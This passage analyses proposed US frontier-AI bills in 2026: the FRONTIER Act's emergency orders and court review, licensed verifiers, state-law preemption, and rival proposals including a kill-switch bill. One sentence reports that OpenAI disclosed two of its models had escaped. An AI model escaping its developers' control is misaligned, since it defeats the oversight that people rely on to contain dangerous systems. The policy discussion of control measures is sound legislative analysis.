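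That burden may be light, because the Secretary need only show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information for a reasonable belief. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer. A developer would get a much more independent decision from the federal trial court in Washington, which could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or contrary to law. The court would have to schedule the case within ten days.

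The bill is most open to legal challenge over the period before a final order, because it bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The Fable restrictions lasted 18 days, and a provisional order that short would end before any judge could examine it. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final one, the developer might never get to court over it. The Secretary could not simply issue another provisional order on the same facts, but by the time the first one lapsed, a rival might have taken the developer's customers.

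The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. It does not cover a developer's claim that the Secretary issued a particular order to punish it for public criticism. Anthropic won on that kind of claim against the Pentagon in California. A judge might still hear the developer's case, because courts require very clear language before they read a law as barring constitutional claims.

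The criminal penalty makes this bar riskier for the government. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use an administrative order to prove a crime if the defendant never had a meaningful chance to have a court review the order. A prosecution for ignoring a provisional order would face that objection.

The term "imminent catastrophic risk" would also cause disputes, because the bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present long before any harm occurs. A model that could foreseeably help a terrorist several years from now arguably presents a catastrophic risk today, so the Secretary could use the definition to stop almost any model with dangerous abilities. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant "imminent" to add a further requirement, and a court would have to decide. Requiring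 that serious harm be likely within a stated period, such as 90 days, would settle the question but might rule out action against a danger that develops slowly.

### Would the bill prevent another letter like the one in June?

The sponsors tried to make this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that broke this rule, a right that export-control law mostly denies developers.

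However, the protection depends on the government's reason for a restriction. An official could attribute the restriction to ordinary espionage or a supplier's reliability rather than catastrophe. If an official gave no reason, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did in June, the developer would have to prove what the reason was. The clause also covers only frontier models, so the government could still use any other powers it has against smaller models.

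A President might claim a constitutional power to stop a model during an attack. Because Congress would have ruled that out, the claim would fall into the category where Justice Jackson thought presidential power was weakest. *Congress moves at tech pace* also raises the practical worry that Commerce has little experience with such emergencies, and that the bill does not explain how the department should work with the agencies that would investigate or defend against an attack.

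### Licensed private verifiers

A very large developer would have to give a verifier access to its records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. Before licensing a verifier, the under secretary would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its testing plan is adequate.

This supervision addresses the constitutional limit on giving public power to private companies. The verifiers would not compete with the developers they assess, unlike the coal producers in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, and they could not give orders. If a verifier recommended a correction, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The bill has no fine for refusing to make the correction, which helps the law survive in court but weakens its oversight.

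A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that nobody has a similar duty to report such risks from developers in the lower tiers, although the Secretary's emergency power covers those developers too.

Verifiers would accept a model's safety measures if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A model that would bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a one in ten chance of causing $500 billion in damage, because the expected damage is $50 billion. Few people would accept a bridge or a reactor on those terms. A developer could also object that the standard is too vague to apply fairly, since nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well. A limit on the probability of disaster would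 avoid weighing deaths against revenue, but verifiers would still have to estimate that probability.

The developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the under secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. Congress's audit office would also report every year on whether the verification industry had stayed independent. But verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury that they caused by willful misconduct.

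There may not be enough qualified verifiers at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent private market for verification does not yet exist, so the government should do the work first and hand it over gradually. That would also remove the incentive to stall, because the duty would not depend on a verifier getting a license. This approach would need a well-funded agency, which the FRONTIER Act does not provide.

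*Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for giving the government no power to investigate an incident, such as subpoena power. This criticism is mostly right for developers in the lower tiers, but it overlooks a useful alternative for the largest ones. After a serious incident, the under secretary could order an extra assessment, in which the verifier would have broad access, and then demand the unedited report and its supporting materials.

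### Which state laws would fall

Congress would preempt state law directly, so preemption would not depend on an agency's authority. States could not enforce requirements on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. They could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set conditions on their own purchases.

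This preemption is narrower than the June draft's but has no expiry date. The June draft would have preempted state rules on AI development more broadly for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption made it "net-negative as written". In a statement on Capitol Releases, Trahan credits criticism from Public Knowledge, a consumer group, with improving the bill, which the group now supports.

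The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws they want to displace. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations", and California would fight over the word "new". The state could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they existed before the federal statute. Developers would answer that "enforce" makes little sense unless it covers existing laws. The developers probably have the better reading, but deleting "new" would avoid a lawsuit.

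The preemption clause covers developers of any AI model, not just frontier models. If the under secretary raised the threshold, some companies would lose their federal duties while states might still be unable to regulate them. A state could argue that the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models, so its clauses on disclosure and audits do not apply to smaller ones. That argument is weaker for incident reporting, because that clause refers generally to incidents "involving an AI model."

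*Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that if a court struck down the disclosure duties, the ban on state laws could survive with no federal duties to replace those laws, because judges usually remove only the invalid part of a statute. Congress could prevent this by providing that the ban ends if the duties do. The September letter to the Senate asks instead for a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further.

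### Who could stop a model under the other proposals

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a license. The bill would override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

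*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would give the power to a different department. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems.

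| Proposal | Who may stop a model | On what proof |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter, under export law | Secretary of Commerce | No public reasons |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination for up to 45 days, then a written finding that a court can review |
| Anthropic's bill | A court, at the government's request | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
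| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence | The system could cause catastrophic harm |

Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, since two of its products went offline in June without such approval, but the idea still has merit. A federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours and review classified evidence in private, so going to court need not take weeks. The bigger risk is that a judge would want firmer proof of a new kind of danger than anyone could have, and would allow an irreversible release, such as the publication of a model's weights.

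Congress could combine the two approaches. The Secretary's order would take effect at once but end after seven days unless a judge found enough evidence to extend it. The government could then act overnight, and a developer would not spend 45 days waiting for a court.

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced another bipartisan effort, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is an outline, so it can't be compared on points like these until there is statutory text. The exact wording matters because a single word in a bill, such as "imminent" or "new," can decide how much power an official has.

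### Detailed or broad?

Two invented clauses on the same subject show what Congress gains and loses with more detail. A detailed version might read:

> No person may release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if, in more than one of 1,000 trials under the test in Appendix A, it gives usable help with making a biological weapon.

A broad version might read:

> The under secretary shall by regulation set the standards that an advanced AI model must meet before release, at the level requisite to protect the public from an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

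The broad version would probably survive a nondelegation challenge. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld a clause requiring the EPA to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health". The words "must meet before release" would also help against a major questions challenge, because they show that Congress meant to let the agency delay a release.

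| What happens later | Detailed clause | Broad clause |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sues | It can dispute the trial results or the constitutionality of the law, but little else | It can also dispute which models are "advanced", which risks are "unreasonable" and whether the agency's reasons hold up |
| The test questions leak | Developers can train models to pass until Congress changes the appendix | The agency can adopt a new test by regulation, perhaps within a year |
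| A model trained with half as much computation is equally dangerous | Its developer can release it | The agency can cover it |
| A new President opposes the policy | The duty remains, though officials may not enforce it | The agency can weaken the standard if it follows the procedure and gives reasons |

Supporters of detailed statutes argue on democratic as well as legal grounds that Congress should decide how much risk the public should bear for the sake of better AI. That is a political choice, and voters can identify the members who made it. Detailed statutes also give developers certainty about what they must do. Since *Slaughter*, giving an agency broad power in practice means giving it to the President, and a member of Congress may not trust the next President with it.

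Supporters of a broad statute can argue that Congress rarely goes back to fix its mistakes. The definitions that decided the net neutrality case were nearly 30 years old, and an appendix of test questions would be out of date much sooner. Members of Congress also have no laboratory to check whether a test measures what they think it measures. And a vague bill may pass when a specific one would fail, because both sides can hope to win the argument later at the agency. But this only postpones the dispute, and companies have more influence than voters at the agency.

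Congress should decide who can be regulated, how much risk is too much, and whether the agency may block a model, because courts will demand clarity on these questions and voters should have a say in them. It should let the agency choose test methods and set computation figures, which the agency should be free to raise or lower. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern in many places but roughly reverses it in two. It prevents the computation figure from being lowered, and it leaves private verifiers to determine acceptable risk using a formula that almost nobody could apply consistently.

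### Where the bills stand after the November elections

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, had pressed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

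The Great American AI Act never got past the discussion stage, and its sponsors moved its core provisions into the FRONTIER Act. They left out its whistleblower protections, so an employee could report an incident confidentially but would have no new protection against dismissal. Anthropic was still promising to rewrite its bill in October, and the SAFE AI Act was an outline. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic risks in October.

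Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Supporters can reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November, but it will have to start over in committee. It would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and the FRONTIER Act would take away some of the freedom that his administration used against Anthropic in June.
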